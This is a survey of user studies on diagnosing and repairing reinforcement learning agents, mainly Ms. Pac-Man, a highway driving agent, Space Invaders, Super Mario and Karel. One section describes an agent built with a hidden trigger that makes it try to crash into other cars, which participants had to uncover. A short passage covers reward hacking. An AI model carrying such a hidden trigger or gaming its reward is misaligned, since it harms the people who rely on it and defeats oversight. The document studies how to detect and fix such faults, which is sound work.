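Participants in this experiment mostly did not know when they were guessing, which makes their low accuracy more serious. They marked themselves "Confident" or "Very Confident" on 859 of their 1,600 answers, and about 38% of those were correct, compared with about 31% of the remaining answers.

Confidence was a useful sign of accuracy only with training clips, where accuracy rose from 31% for "Unconfident" answers to 60% for "Very Confident" ones. With saliency maps, only about 24% of the 188 confident or very confident answers were right. With reward forecasts, accuracy stayed between 31% and 37% from "Unconfident" to "Very Confident". So people could judge somewhat how well they were doing when the explanation was informative, but barely could when it wasn't.

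The time people took to answer was not a much better guide to whether they were right. With next-action descriptions, right answers took longer than wrong ones (p = 0.029), perhaps because people were imagining how the move might serve each goal. But Towers and colleagues ran this test once for each of the four kinds of explanation, and four tests have about a 19% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck. Across the whole survey, people who took longer were somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of 0.325, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between people.

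Participants had little incentive to take their time. The median participant finished the survey, including all 16 goal questions, in just over 14 minutes. Some said the task or the explanations had confused them, and Towers and colleagues regret not including attention checks during the survey. The results reflect quick judgements by members of the public, and more patient people might do better.

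### Letting people choose what to watch

If watching an agent is what helps people, choosing which situations to watch might help them more. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) built a system that offers this choice and tried it on an agent that drives a green car among blue ones on a four-lane highway. The system stores recordings of the agent's driving and labels every frame with simple facts, such as the car's lane and whether it is behind another car. Users pick conditions from drop-down menus for the start and end of a clip and the stretch between them. The system turns their choices into a formula and searches the recordings for clips that satisfy it.

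Suppose someone wants to see the car start in lane 1 behind another car, and stay behind a car until it reaches lane 4. The formula is

(lane-1 ∧ behind) ∧ X(behind U lane-4),

where ∧ means "and", X means "from the next frame" and U means "until". Users work only with the menus, which allow 30,000 different queries.

Laypeople could use the menus. Amitai and colleagues asked 40 people recruited through Prolific to match queries with clips and with written descriptions, then excluded two who had finished suspiciously fast. Each question had four options, and about 90% of the remaining participants chose correctly on four of the six questions. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from overlooking the condition on the middle of the clip. But this group did not have to find faults in an agent.

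For the debugging study, Amitai and colleagues recruited 13 graduate students who had each taken at least one course in AI or machine learning. The researchers built the agent to be debugged by joining two trained policies with a hidden trigger. Policy A drives normally. As soon as the car is in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, policy B takes over and tries to crash into other vehicles.

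Eight students used the query system. The other five watched clips from a fixed sequence of 40, selected by an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS that looks for important and varied moments. All of them worked through three tasks, thinking aloud with a researcher present:

1. *Elimination.* They investigated a practice agent, which switches to favouring the top lane, and chose its trigger from four options.
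2. *Hypothesis generation.* They watched two clips of the crashing agent, learned that it was trying to collide with other cars, and suggested what might set it off.
3. *Verification.* They used their system to test those ideas, could add new ones, and settled on a single answer.

All eight query users solved the elimination task by requesting clips for one option after another. Students with the fixed sequence had to wait for relevant clips to appear and mostly chose whichever option they had seen most often.

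For the crashing agent, the researchers awarded 3 points for naming the exact trigger, 2 for including it among several suggestions, 1 for a partly correct answer (such as "above another car" in any lane) and 0 for an unrelated one.

| | Query system | Fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8 | 5 |
| Mean score before testing ideas | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Exact trigger as final answer | 4 | 1 |
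| Clips watched during verification, mean | 30 | 47 |

The final scores favour the query system, but four out of eight against one out of five is very weak evidence. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives p ≈ 0.56. The groups also differed at the start, although everyone had seen the same two clips. Four of the five students with the fixed sequence had the right trigger among their first suggestions, compared with two of the eight query users. The query users therefore had more room to improve, and the fixed-sequence group had more room to get worse.

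The students' behavior in the verification task is more informative than their scores. To establish that lane 2 is part of the trigger, a person needs to see the car drive normally when it is above another car in a different lane. One query user asked for clips of the car above another in lane 2 and watched it lose control. The student then dropped the lane from the query, moved the car to other lanes, tested lane 2 without the second car, and correctly concluded that both conditions were necessary, all in about eight minutes. Students with the fixed sequence could not request such a comparison. Three of the five abandoned the correct trigger for a vaguer answer, and one said that even 100 more videos would not help without a way to refute the idea.

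Another query user first thought the car was trying to catch up with faster traffic, and found the real trigger only after nine queries and 72 clips. But one of the eight grew more confident in an answer that was only partly right, which Amitai and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias.

The test agent also suited the system unusually well, because its trigger was a combination of two items that people could select from the search menus. The menus had no controls for speed or distance, which laypeople in the usability study asked for, so nobody could have searched directly for a trigger that depended on either. A search also cannot find a trigger that never occurred in the recordings.

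No one has tested whether laypeople could complete this task. Amitai and colleagues chose students with some AI background partly to shorten the learning period, and partly because crowd workers want to finish quickly and have little reason to explore.

### Pictures of what would have changed the agent's action

A *counterfactual* explanation shows a slightly altered situation in which the agent would have acted differently. Suppose Pac-Man takes a long detour to reach a pill. The agent may be avoiding a ghost, or it may have failed to learn the short route. If it takes the short route once the ghost is removed, it was probably avoiding the ghost. Formally, given a state s in which the policy π chooses action a, the method searches for a state s′ that is as close as possible to s but in which π chooses a different action a′.

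Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, used such pictures to help people identify an agent with a blind spot. They trained two agents to play *Space Invaders*, one of which could not see the part of the screen containing the player's ship. The two agents scored about equally. The researchers had tried other blind spots, but some were too easy to notice. For instance, an agent that saw only half the screen stayed in that half.

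The 60 participants were not experts in machine learning. About half were undergraduates and half came from the local community, and none was over 40. They played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. Then they said which agent was malfunctioning and which of four kinds of object it could not see. Next, they studied ten screenshots from each agent. Every screenshot was paired with an altered version and an image highlighting the differences. Participants noted which objects each agent seemed to respond to, saw a chart of their own notes, and answered the questions again.

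Thirty participants saw screenshots altered by a neural network trained to make small changes. The other 30 saw the most similar real frame, out of 25 million, in which the agent had acted differently.

| | Generated images | Real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the flawed agent from videos alone | 17 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Picked it after the explanations | 27 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Named the blind spot from videos alone | 0% | 0% |
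| Named the blind spot after the explanations | 60% | 17% |

The generated images worked because the ship never moved in the pictures for the flawed agent, whose decisions didn't depend on the ship's position. The real frames often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways, and sometimes the ship had moved too, which hid the flaw. The fall from 19 to 14 could easily be chance (p = 0.14), but there was no sign that the real frames helped. Both groups spent time on explanations and saw a chart of their notes, so practice or the chart alone is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

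None of the 60 participants identified both the agent and its blind spot from the videos, although guessing would succeed one time in eight, or for about seven of them. Perhaps it did not occur to anyone that an agent could play well without seeing its own ship.

However, when Huber and colleagues fed pictures made by Olson and colleagues' method back into the same two agents, only 17% to 18% of the pictures produced the intended action. Most were therefore not true counterfactuals, even though they led people to the right diagnosis. To diagnose this particular flaw, it was enough that the method left irrelevant objects unchanged. A person who relied on such pictures to learn *why* an agent made a particular move would often be misled.

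Huber and colleagues developed a method for generating counterfactual pictures, which had the intended effect in 46% to 70% of cases. They tested it on a question closer to goal identification. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards, showed crowd workers five typical moments from each, and asked them to name the object that mattered most to each agent's strategy. The average score out of 3 was 0.8 for people without counterfactuals, 1.18 for people with pictures from the older method, and 1.65 for people with the new pictures. The gap between 0.8 and 1.65 is statistically significant but may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers excluded people who had not looked at any of the counterfactuals. This rule could only remove careless participants from the groups that had counterfactuals. After all exclusions, 23 of 30 people remained in the group with the new pictures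 and all 30 in the group without counterfactuals.

Participants who understood the agents better were no better at choosing between them. When the same participants had to say which of two agents they would pick to score more points or to survive longer, all three groups did equally well. Huber and colleagues point out that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. People often assume that the agent that survives longest will score the most, but an aggressive agent can score more by hunting ghosts. An overseer who correctly identifies an agent's goal must still work out what that goal will lead to.

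### A picture of the kitchen the agent expected

In these experiments the fault was in the agent's training or its view of the screen. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* studies an agent that goes wrong because its surroundings have changed. The agent made coffee in a small grid world, using odd recipes that might involve lava or milk straight from a cow, so that participants could not rely on common sense. Once the agent was trained, the researchers removed, moved or blocked an object, and the agent failed to complete the recipe or completed it inefficiently.

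To generate an explanation, the system starts with the action the user would have preferred. The agent's transition model predicts the state that action would have led to. The researchers trained a second model to estimate Pr(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ), the probability of each possible earlier state given the action and the state that followed. This model works backwards from the predicted state to draw the scene in which the agent would have chosen the preferred action.

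All 70 crowd workers watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw a picture with each snapshot showing the scene the agent had expected. Participants then chose one of four objects as the cause and one of four phrases describing what had happened to it. Random guessing among the 16 combinations would be right about 6% of the time.

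| What the researchers changed | Correct with pictures (37 people) | Correct without (33 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked access to an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The pictures helped a lot in every scenario and didn't slow people down, with both groups averaging a little over three and a half minutes per scenario. The hardest scenario involved removing an unnecessary object, and even people with pictures failed it nearly three times out of four. To get it right, they had to accept that the agent had come to depend on something irrelevant to its task, a common fault in learned agents that people don't naturally suspect.

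The researchers made the test easier in some ways than a real investigation would be. They deliberately trained each agent in one unchanging kitchen, so a picture of what the agent expected closely resembled that kitchen. Participants could compare this picture with the snapshot and look for differences. The researchers also included the moment when the agent first went off course. They suggest that users could apply the diagnosis by rearranging the room, but they did not ask anyone to try.

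### Explanations that people liked and explanations that worked

Across these experiments, people did well when the explanation showed them the answer or something close to it. A picture of the expected kitchen contained the missing object. Images in which the ship never moved pointed to the blind spot, and clips of the car in other lanes isolated the trigger. For goals, seeing what the agent did next helped more than seeing which pixels had influenced one move. However, the researchers always knew what kind of fault they had planted and chose an explanation to suit it. An overseer who doesn't know whether to look for a wrong goal, a blind spot or a trigger would first have to decide which kind of explanation to use.

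Users' opinions are a poor guide to that decision. In the *Ms. Pac-Man* experiment, people rated from 1 to 5 how well each explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal. Next-action descriptions averaged 3.50 and training clips 3.56, although people using the clips were right nearly twice as often as people using the descriptions. Reward forecasts received the lowest rating, 3.01, but produced the second-highest accuracy.

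Other experiments found similar mismatches. All 60 of Olson and colleagues' participants said the explanations were useful, including the 30 who saw real frames and did not perform any better. Huber and colleagues found that people who received no counterfactuals were more satisfied (3.77 out of 5) than those who saw pictures from the older method (3.20), even though they scored lower. Some participants complained of visual flaws in the generated images. Interpreting an extra picture also takes more work, so people may have rated the pictures lower even when they helped them reach the right answer.

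People who don't know the right answer can judge whether an explanation was clear and pleasant to use, but not whether it led them to the right conclusion. A high rating for "Ms. Pac-Man will move left" may reflect only that the sentence is clear. Satisfaction sometimes rises with accuracy, as it did with the pictures of the kitchen, where people also reported more trust and less mental effort. But their ratings alone could not have shown that their accuracy had improved, since the 30 people who found the real frames useful were no better at picking out the flawed agent after seeing them.

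## Repairing a Super Mario bot: the method, the time taken and the success on each bug

In those experiments, the people who worked out an agent's goal, blind spot or trigger had no way to correct the agent. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi let their 13 participants correct a Super Mario bot. When Mario did something wrong, a participant could ask why, read a short explanation, and rewrite it to say what Mario should have done and for what purpose. The system then turned the rewritten explanation into a policy patch. Twelve of the 13 got the bot through a level where it had failed at three points, and the three repairs took about 25 minutes on average.

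### The bot before anyone repaired it

The repair tool grew out of *MarioMix* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021), which let users assemble a Mario player from 11 ready-made bots. The researchers had written a separate reward function for each bot, so that one would rush through the level, another would avoid enemies and another would collect every coin it could. Two professional game developers with no academic background in machine learning tried *MarioMix* for 40 to 60 minutes. They could assign a different bot to each stretch of a level, but they couldn't change how any of the bots played. One of them wanted Mario to kill a Koopa Troopa, a turtle-like enemy, and then use its shell to kill the others, but the tool offered no way to request this.

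These bots choose their actions from a simplified description of the screen. In MarioMix, the description consists of a 3-by-3 grid of terrain, the horizontal and vertical positions of the two nearest enemies (each sorted into seven bands), and whether there is a cliff ahead. Mario has ten possible actions: walking, running, jumping or quick-jumping to either side, jumping on the spot, and doing nothing.

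Arzate Cruz and Ramirez Uresti (2018), in *HRLB⌃2*, describe the underlying learning method, which they first used for a bot that plays *Street Fighter IV*. The system starts by building a transition model, essentially by counting. If N(s, a) is the number of times it has recorded action a in state s, and N(s, a, s′) is the number of those times that state s′ came next, the estimate is

T(s, a, s′) = N(s, a, s′) ÷ N(s, a).

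If Mario has run right towards a nearby enemy 40 times and died on 30 of them, the model gives a 75% chance of death. The system then computes a policy from these estimates by value iteration, a standard procedure that works out how much reward each state is worth in the long run:

V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

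The bot could therefore fail in a level built from unfamiliar situations. Where N(s, a) is zero or very small, the estimate of T is missing or unreliable, and the error carries over to the policy. Arzate Cruz and Ramirez Uresti concede that an accurate transition model needs more data than anyone can realistically collect from human players, so they let the bot explore on its own to fill some of the gaps. Their format also lets an expert hand-code what the bot should do in particular situations, which overrides bad behaviour caused by a wrong prediction. The Mario repair tool offers a similar override to people who couldn't write that code.

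### Asking why, and rewriting the answer

Questions of the form "why did" and "why didn't" come from ordinary debugging. In 2004, Ko and Myers, in *Designing the Whyline*, built them into Alice, a programming environment in which people create 3D animations by dragging tiles of code. They had earlier watched people program in Alice, and 68% of the questions that came up after something went wrong were "why didn't" questions, about an expected event that had not happened. Half of all the errors they recorded came from false assumptions that programmers had made while trying to fix an earlier error, so an answer that corrects the assumption early can save work.

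The Whyline answers such a question by tracing which code ran and which condition stopped the expected code from running. A learned policy has no such chain of statements, so the Mario tool fills in a sentence template from the bot's variables. The template gives the features of the situation that favour the action, how certain it is that the action is safe, the action itself and the goal it serves.

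The user repairs the bot by editing the same sentence. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi printed a worked example on their conference poster, in which Mario runs towards an enemy and the user would like him to jump on it:

| Part of the explanation | The bot's version | The user's version |
|---|---|---|
| Features | EnemyDistanceX is b3; Box5Type is air | EnemyDistanceX is b3; EnemyDistanceY is b2 |
| Action | RunRight | NeutralJump |
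| Goal | Make Progress in X | Kill an Enemy |

"NeutralJump" is a jump on the spot, "Make Progress in X" means moving along the level, and b2 and b3 are presumably bands of distance. The user changed all three editable parts. Their version no longer requires the fifth terrain square to be empty, and it adds a condition on the enemy's height.

This form is demanding to fill in, even though it is written entirely in English. The user has to know that the enemy's height matters and which band it falls in, and has to choose an action and a goal from the lists. But filling it in is more like writing a rule for sorting e-mail than training a network.

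The "why didn't" answers on the poster are less useful than they look. Before the repair, the reason given for not jumping is that jumping would be worse in the long run, and that Mario is more likely to die unless he runs right. After the repair, the reason given for not running right is the same, with the two actions swapped. Both answers seem to concern the same moment in an unchanged game. The patch may have shifted the odds somewhat by changing what Mario does next, but such a complete reversal suggests that the answers largely restate the current policy's choice. If so, a user can learn from them what the bot will do, but can't use them to check whether an edit was a good idea.

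One part of the second answer does help the user in practice. According to it, Mario would still run right if EnemyDistanceY were "no", which presumably means that there is no enemy at a relevant height. The user can therefore see at least one kind of situation in which the patch leaves the old behaviour unchanged.

### From an edited sentence to a policy patch

An edited explanation specifies only one action, and killing an enemy or clearing an obstacle usually takes several. The system has to find the rest by trial and error:

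1. It takes the user's suggested action first.
2. From then on it follows the old policy, but at each step it may take a random action instead. The probability of a random action is 0.2 on the first attempt.
3. If Mario fails to reach the user's goal, the system adds 0.05 to that probability and tries again.
4. After three successes, it stops and copies the result to every state that matches the user's features.

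After f failures, then, the probability of a random action at any step is

ε = 0.2 + 0.05f.

The only reward during this search comes from the goal the user picked. The bot's original reward function plays no part.

Starting with mostly old behaviour makes sense when the old policy is good at nearly everything. On the first attempt, the chance of no random move in the five moves after the suggested action is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the search will probably be short if the old policy can finish the job once Mario has made the right first move. The search gradually relies less on the old policy if it keeps leading him back into trouble. After four failures, the chance of five moves with no random one is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, and after 16 failures the formula gives ε = 1, so every move would be random.

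The user's suggestion saves the system a lot of searching. If getting past an obstacle requires one particular action at one particular moment, and the old policy never chooses it, the system has to find it through random moves. With those moves spread evenly over ten actions, the chance of choosing the right one on the first attempt is 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. Over the first ten attempts, with ε rising each time, the chance is about 35%. A user who names the action makes this search unnecessary. This may be the main contribution a lay person makes, because anyone who has played the game can see that Mario should jump, while the system would take a while to find that out.

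The stopping rule is lenient, however. A sequence of moves that works only half the time has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding three times in a row. And because only the chosen goal earns a reward, an attempt to kill an enemy can count as a success even if Mario lands somewhere he can't escape from.

Copying the result to every matching state makes the method practical but also creates most of the risk. Without it, the user would have to repeat the repair for every slightly different arrangement of the screen. If each of the nine terrain squares in MarioMix's description of the screen can hold a platform, a coin block, a coin or nothing, there are 4⁹ × 7⁴ × 2, or about 1.26 billion, possible descriptions. A patch that specifies only the two coordinates of one enemy matches one in 49 of them, or about 26 million. Most of those never occur in play, but some that do will have a cliff in front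 of Mario or a platform above his head, and the system may not have encountered either when it searched for its solution.

Bug B1, where the relevant feature is a pipe, follows the same steps from question to patch. A player might ask why Mario didn't jump to the right. After reading which features and goal led to the current action, the player could keep the pipe as the condition, change the action to a jump to the right, and keep progress along the level as the goal. The system would make that jump, try to continue from there, and increase the share of random moves each time Mario failed to advance. After three successes, the new behaviour would apply wherever the same description of a pipe matched. The bot's answer about B1 uses "pipe" as a value, but the published list of state variables doesn't include it, so another team could not rebuild the patch exactly from the description.

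### Thirteen players and three bugs

The researchers labelled the level's three trouble spots B1, B2 and B3. Participants had to get Mario through all three and could also change his behaviour in other ways. Eight of the 13 participants came from computer science.

Twelve of the thirteen participants completed the level, and the other could not repair B3. The table compares their results with those of eight bots that the researchers retrained with altered reward functions. The exact binomial intervals were calculated for this report from the counts.

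| Bug | Participants who repaired it | 95% interval | Retrained bots that got past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 13 of 13 | 75% to 100% | 0 of 8 |
| B2 | 13 of 13 | 75% to 100% | 6 of 8 |
| B3 | 12 of 13 | 64% to 99.8% | 6 of 8 |

Even at the lower end of the last interval, nearly two-thirds of people like these participants would succeed, which is a strong result from 13 people and doesn't depend on subtle statistics.

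The result may not hold for every kind of user. Only one person in the study failed, so at least four of the five participants from outside computer science completed the level. This shows that people without a technical background could use the method. But four successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate between 28% and 99.5%, and even five out of five would be compatible with a rate as low as 48%. All the participants had also played the game, so they could recognise a bad move at once. Someone who had never seen a Mario game would first have had to learn what a bad move looks like.

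Only 8 of the 13 participants said that they had managed to make every change they wanted, for an interval of about 32% to 86%. (They are not necessarily the eight computer scientists.) So at least four of the twelve who got Mario through the level wanted some other change that they could not make. This figure comes closer than the completion rate to measuring how often the tool can do what a user has in mind, because completing the level required getting past only three obstacles.

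Participants took 24.67 minutes on average to repair the three bugs, or about eight minutes per bug. Their total time on the platform ranged from 30 to 190 minutes, so they evidently spent much of it on other things, including inventing their own playing styles.

The reported mean of 24.67 minutes may exclude the participant who failed. If times were recorded in whole minutes, no total for 13 people gives that mean (320 minutes gives 24.62 and 321 gives 24.69), but a total of 296 minutes for 12 people does. This is only a hint, because times recorded to the second could give 24.67 for all 13. In the extreme case, where the participant who failed was also the one who stayed for 190 minutes and spent all of it on the bugs, the mean for all 13 would be (296 + 190) ÷ 13, or about 37 minutes, which is about 50% higher.

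### Eight bots retrained with different rewards

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also tried to fix the level by *reward shaping*, in which a developer steers what the agent learns by adding rewards or penalties, F, to the original reward function, R, so that the new function is R′ = R + F. For example, a developer might add a small bonus for jumping to get Mario over more obstacles. They trained eight bots this way, and each took 3 to 7 hours. Two of the eight fixed none of the bugs, and the other six fixed B2 and B3 but not B1.

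The 25 minutes spent on repair were a person's attention, whereas the 3 to 7 hours of retraining were computer time, during which the developer can do something else. A developer with eight computers could also train all eight bots overnight. The ratio of the two times, between 7 and 17, is therefore not a fair measure of how much faster people were with the repair tool. Both times also leave out some of the work. The training hours exclude the time it took to think up and write the reward functions. The 25 minutes exclude the training of the original bot, without which there would have been nothing to patch, and the experts' work in designing the state features and the interface.

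A fair comparison would give two groups of similar people the same bugs and the same number of hours, with one group using the repair tool and the other a simple reward editor. It would count hands-on time and waiting time separately. Waiting probably affects lay users in a way that machine hours don't measure. Someone who waits five hours for each result can't try several ideas in an afternoon, as they could if they saw the effect of each edit soon after making it. The baseline does support this narrower claim.

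The 3 to 7 hours are also a little surprising, because Arzate Cruz and Igarashi wrote that they chose MarioMix's learning method partly to avoid retraining the bot for every new reward function. The system can in principle keep its transition model and recompute only the policy. Changing a reward evidently still took a noticeable amount of time, perhaps because recomputing the policy is slow or because the bots needed fresh experience of the new level before their transition models were useful there.

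All 13 people fixed B1, but none of the eight bots did. One plausible reason is that value iteration multiplies rewards by their predicted probabilities. If the transition model gives Mario almost no chance of getting past the pipe, a larger reward for getting past it will hardly change the policy. On this reading, the fault is in the transition model, and participants fixed the failure without changing the model because a patch makes Mario jump whatever the model predicts.

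That remains a guess. The eight reward functions are only a few of an unlimited number, and a ninth might have worked. The researchers also wrote each reward function in advance, while the participants could watch Mario fail, adjust the patch and try again. This freedom to aim at a specific spot may explain some of the advantage on B1.

A bonus for jumping applies everywhere, so a developer who adds one to get Mario over a pipe may end up with a bot that jumps through the whole level. A patch changes behaviour only in situations that match its description. This also makes patches poorly suited to making Mario more cautious in general, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi list the difficulty of such global changes as a limitation of the method.

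Repairing a reward function carries a further risk that a test straight after training can miss. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) examines a method that adds a learned correction to a faulty reward function. The repaired rewards generally still worked when the researchers trained new agents on them, and when they trained for longer. In a simulated glucose-monitoring task, however, the agent's behaviour deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used. The resulting advice is to train a new agent for the same number of steps as the repair, which a lay user could hardly be expected to know.

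### What getting through the level establishes

The success rate in this study is far higher than in the experiments where people searched for wrong predictions or guessed at goals, but this does not show that repairing an agent is easier than diagnosing it.

Mario stopped moving or died at the same place every time, so participants didn't have to work out whether anything was wrong. They could also tell right away whether a repair had worked, because Mario either got past the obstacle or didn't. The people who guessed at Ms. Pac-Man's goal had no such signal. Participants repairing Mario could keep trying for as long as they liked, even for more than three hours, and failed attempts had no consequences. The 12 out of 13 is a rate of *eventual* success under those conditions. Repeated failed attempts would be less acceptable when repairing a physical robot, such as a delivery robot that falls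 down stairs.

Without a control group, the study also cannot rule out that the edit form alone would have been enough. A player who sees Mario stuck at a pipe knows he should jump, and could pick the features, action and goal from menus without reading the bot's reasons. The study could have tested this by giving half the participants the form without the questions.

Ko and Myers compared debugging with and without the Whyline, though imperfectly. They gave master's students in human-computer interaction 90 minutes to build a Pac-Man game to six specifications. Four students worked without the Whyline, and five others had it in a later study. Their programming experience ranged from beginner to extensive. Six debugging problems came up in identical form in both studies, and the Whyline cut the time spent on them by an average factor of 7.8. Students with the Whyline also completed an average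 of 3.2 of the six specifications, compared with 2.25 for those without it.

The two groups in that comparison took part in separate studies rather than being randomly assigned, and Ko and Myers improved the tool between sessions. The first student found the tool useful for none of her three questions, and the last found it useful for all five. With so few people, one or two unusually able students could account for some of the gap. But the comparison does address the right question, which is whether people debug better with the answers than without them. The Mario study included no such comparison.

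The study also reports no regression test. Completing the level is a partial test, because the system copies each patch to every matching state. A patch that badly disrupted another part of the level would have stopped Mario there, and the participant would have noticed. But a patch could still make Mario lose coins, take needless risks or play worse in other levels without stopping him in this one. An obvious test would have been to run the repaired bot on its original training level.

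Two recent experiments with automated repair, both without human participants, show that such damage is common enough to look for. In *Trace2Skill* (2026), a system added successive patches to a language-model agent that works on spreadsheets. One step turned 57 failures into successes and 21 successes into failures. At another step, 26 tasks improved and 46 got worse. Counting only the newly solved tasks would have made both steps look like improvements. No patch had targeted any of these tasks, so the losses were all side effects. Some may be noise, since such agents can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, but noise alone would not produce 46 losses against 26 gains.

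The second experiment uses patches much like Mario's. In *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads*, Zhu and Chang (2026) had automated editors revise a simulated hotel's pricing policy, stored as a table of 9,000 cells indexed by time, remaining rooms and market conditions. An editor could change a whole block of cells at once, just as a Mario patch changes every state that fits its description. The aim was to make the policy behave more like an approved reference policy. The researchers then ran each finished policy once on 5,000 simulated booking periods not used in the editing.

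The tree-search editor matched the reference policy's overall mix of prices better than any other editor. Its distance from that mix was 0.214 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.266 for an editor based on a language model. Yet its revenue per available room was only 98.91, compared with 108.47 for the language-model editor and 108.75 for the reference policy. The tree search was evidently charging many of its prices at the wrong times.

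Participants in the Mario study had a better measure than that because they watched the outcome itself, but they had no separate test. The study judged their patches on the same level they had watched while writing them. A patch could therefore pass by suiting the exact layout of pipes and enemies in that level. The study did not measure whether it would also help in a level that nobody had used to write it.

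The percentages for two of the survey questions imply 14 and 18 answers, but only 13 people took part, so some must have given more than one answer. On the question with 18 answers, an option chosen by nine people would be reported as 50%, even though 69% of participants chose it. These percentages rank the options reasonably well, but they don't show what share of participants held each view.

### Changes the patches cannot make

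The method needs a bot that already plays fairly well. The search for a patch takes most of its moves from the old policy, and copying a few successful moves into matching states can't teach an incompetent bot the whole game. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe the tool as a way to fix bugs and make small adjustments. The level suited that purpose because the bot had trouble in only three spots and could handle the rest.

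Users also have to choose from a fixed list of goals. "Kill an Enemy" is on the list, but a user can't point at a particular enemy or block and tell Mario to go there. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi propose letting users build a goal from any element on the screen, to help participants who could not make all their changes. The developer who wanted Mario to use a shell as a weapon had met a similar barrier with the earlier tool.

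The features set a harder limit, because the researchers chose them by hand before any repairs began. If two situations have the same description but call for different actions, no patch can separate them. Suppose Mario should jump when an enemy is walking towards him and wait when it is walking away. The description in MarioMix records where the two nearest enemies are but not which way they are heading, so a user who understood the difference would still have no way to enter it.

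Patches can also conflict with each other. One might tell Mario to kill an enemy at a certain distance, and another to collect a coin from the block above him. Each works when tested alone, but when the enemy and the block appear together, both patches apply and their goals conflict. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi warn about this kind of contradiction. Participants had little chance to encounter it because three bugs need only a few patches. Over months of use, patches would accumulate, and anyone adding a new one would need a way to find which existing patches it overlaps with.

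Moving the tool to another game would mean choosing new features, actions and goals, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi say that adapting MarioMix would require a machine learning expert. The 25 minutes that a player needs to repair Mario come after that work and do not include the time it takes.

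## Repair by editing programs, giving instructions and showing demonstrations

The Mario players corrected their bot by filling in a short form. In other experiments, people have rewritten an agent's program, rearranged its decision tree, given it advice in plain English, or taken the controls to show it what to do. These methods require different skills from the user and differ in how much the system must infer.

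The general idea came from work on systems simpler than agents. In 2009, Kulesza and colleagues studied end users debugging a learned program. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues developed an approach in which the system explains its predictions and the user corrects the system by correcting the explanation. Their system was a text classifier, which sorts text into categories. A misfiled text is a self-contained mistake, and a reader can see which category it belongs in. An agent's bad move may do no visible harm until many moves later, so good results with a classifier would not show that people can repair an agent in the same way.

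| Route | What the user supplies | What the system does with it | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program editing | Changes to single commands | Runs the edited program | Reward on the same task |
| Tree editing | New conditions, actions and probabilities | Plays the next game with the edited tree | Team score over four games |
| Instructions and demonstrations | Advice in English and recorded driving | Builds a policy from the advice and fits its numbers to the driving | Speed on familiar and new tracks |
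| One demonstration and an answer | A correct run, and a judgement about whether a detail matters | Makes varied copies of the run and retrains on them | Accuracy of the judgements, and how much data retraining needed |

### Editing a program line by line

Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, built LEAPS, a system whose policies are short programs instead of neural networks. The programs control Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. LEAPS searches for a program that earns a high reward, and a person who knows the commands can then read and change it.

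Three people tried to improve LEAPS programs that had fallen short. They had programming experience but did not know this language or the tasks. Trivedi and colleagues thank three people by name for taking part, which suggests they were acquaintances rather than recruits from the general public. Each person had 30 minutes per program, including time to work out what it did. They first changed up to five statements, then started again with a limit of three. Adding, removing or altering one command or loop counted as one change.

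In the FourCorner task, Karel has to put a marker in each corner of the grid. The program that LEAPS had found took one step, turned right over and over, put down a single marker and turned twice more. With three changes, one participant gave it this ending:

```
repeat 4 times:
    repeat 9 times:
        move
    putMarker
    turnRight
```

The participant added two loops and a move, and kept most of the turns that looked useless. The reward rose from 0.25 to a perfect 1.0.

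However, the number 9 works only on a grid of this size. On a larger grid, the participant's program would put its markers in the wrong places. Trivedi and colleagues' own solution moves Karel forward while the square ahead is clear, so it works on a grid of any size. Both programs earn the maximum reward on the original grid, so the problem can't be detected from the reward there.

The other tasks were TopOff, in which Karel adds a marker wherever there is already one, and Harvester, in which it collects a marker from every square.

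| Task | Original reward | Up to 3 changes | Up to 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Harvester | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Trivedi and colleagues report average improvements of 97.1% with three changes and 125% with five. FourCorner raises those averages a lot because its starting reward is so low that a gain of half a point is a 200% improvement. If the rewards are averaged across the tasks first, they rise from 0.53 to 0.85 with three changes and 0.94 with five, which are still large gains of about 61% and 78%.

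If each corner in FourCorner is worth a quarter of the reward, the mean of 0.75 and standard deviation of 0.35 after three changes fit only one set of three individual scores (1.0, 1.0 and 0.25). Two people solved the task and the third made no progress. After five changes, the scores become 1.0, 1.0 and 0.75. Because results differed so much between three programmers, a much larger trial is needed to estimate how often the tool works.

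The participants also had unusually good feedback. The editing screen played the current program and displayed its reward next to the original program's reward and the best one so far. Participants could try a change, check the reward and undo the change if it didn't help, without understanding why the original program had failed. The study did not compare them with, for example, a computer that tried random changes and kept the best, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from diagnosing the bugs.

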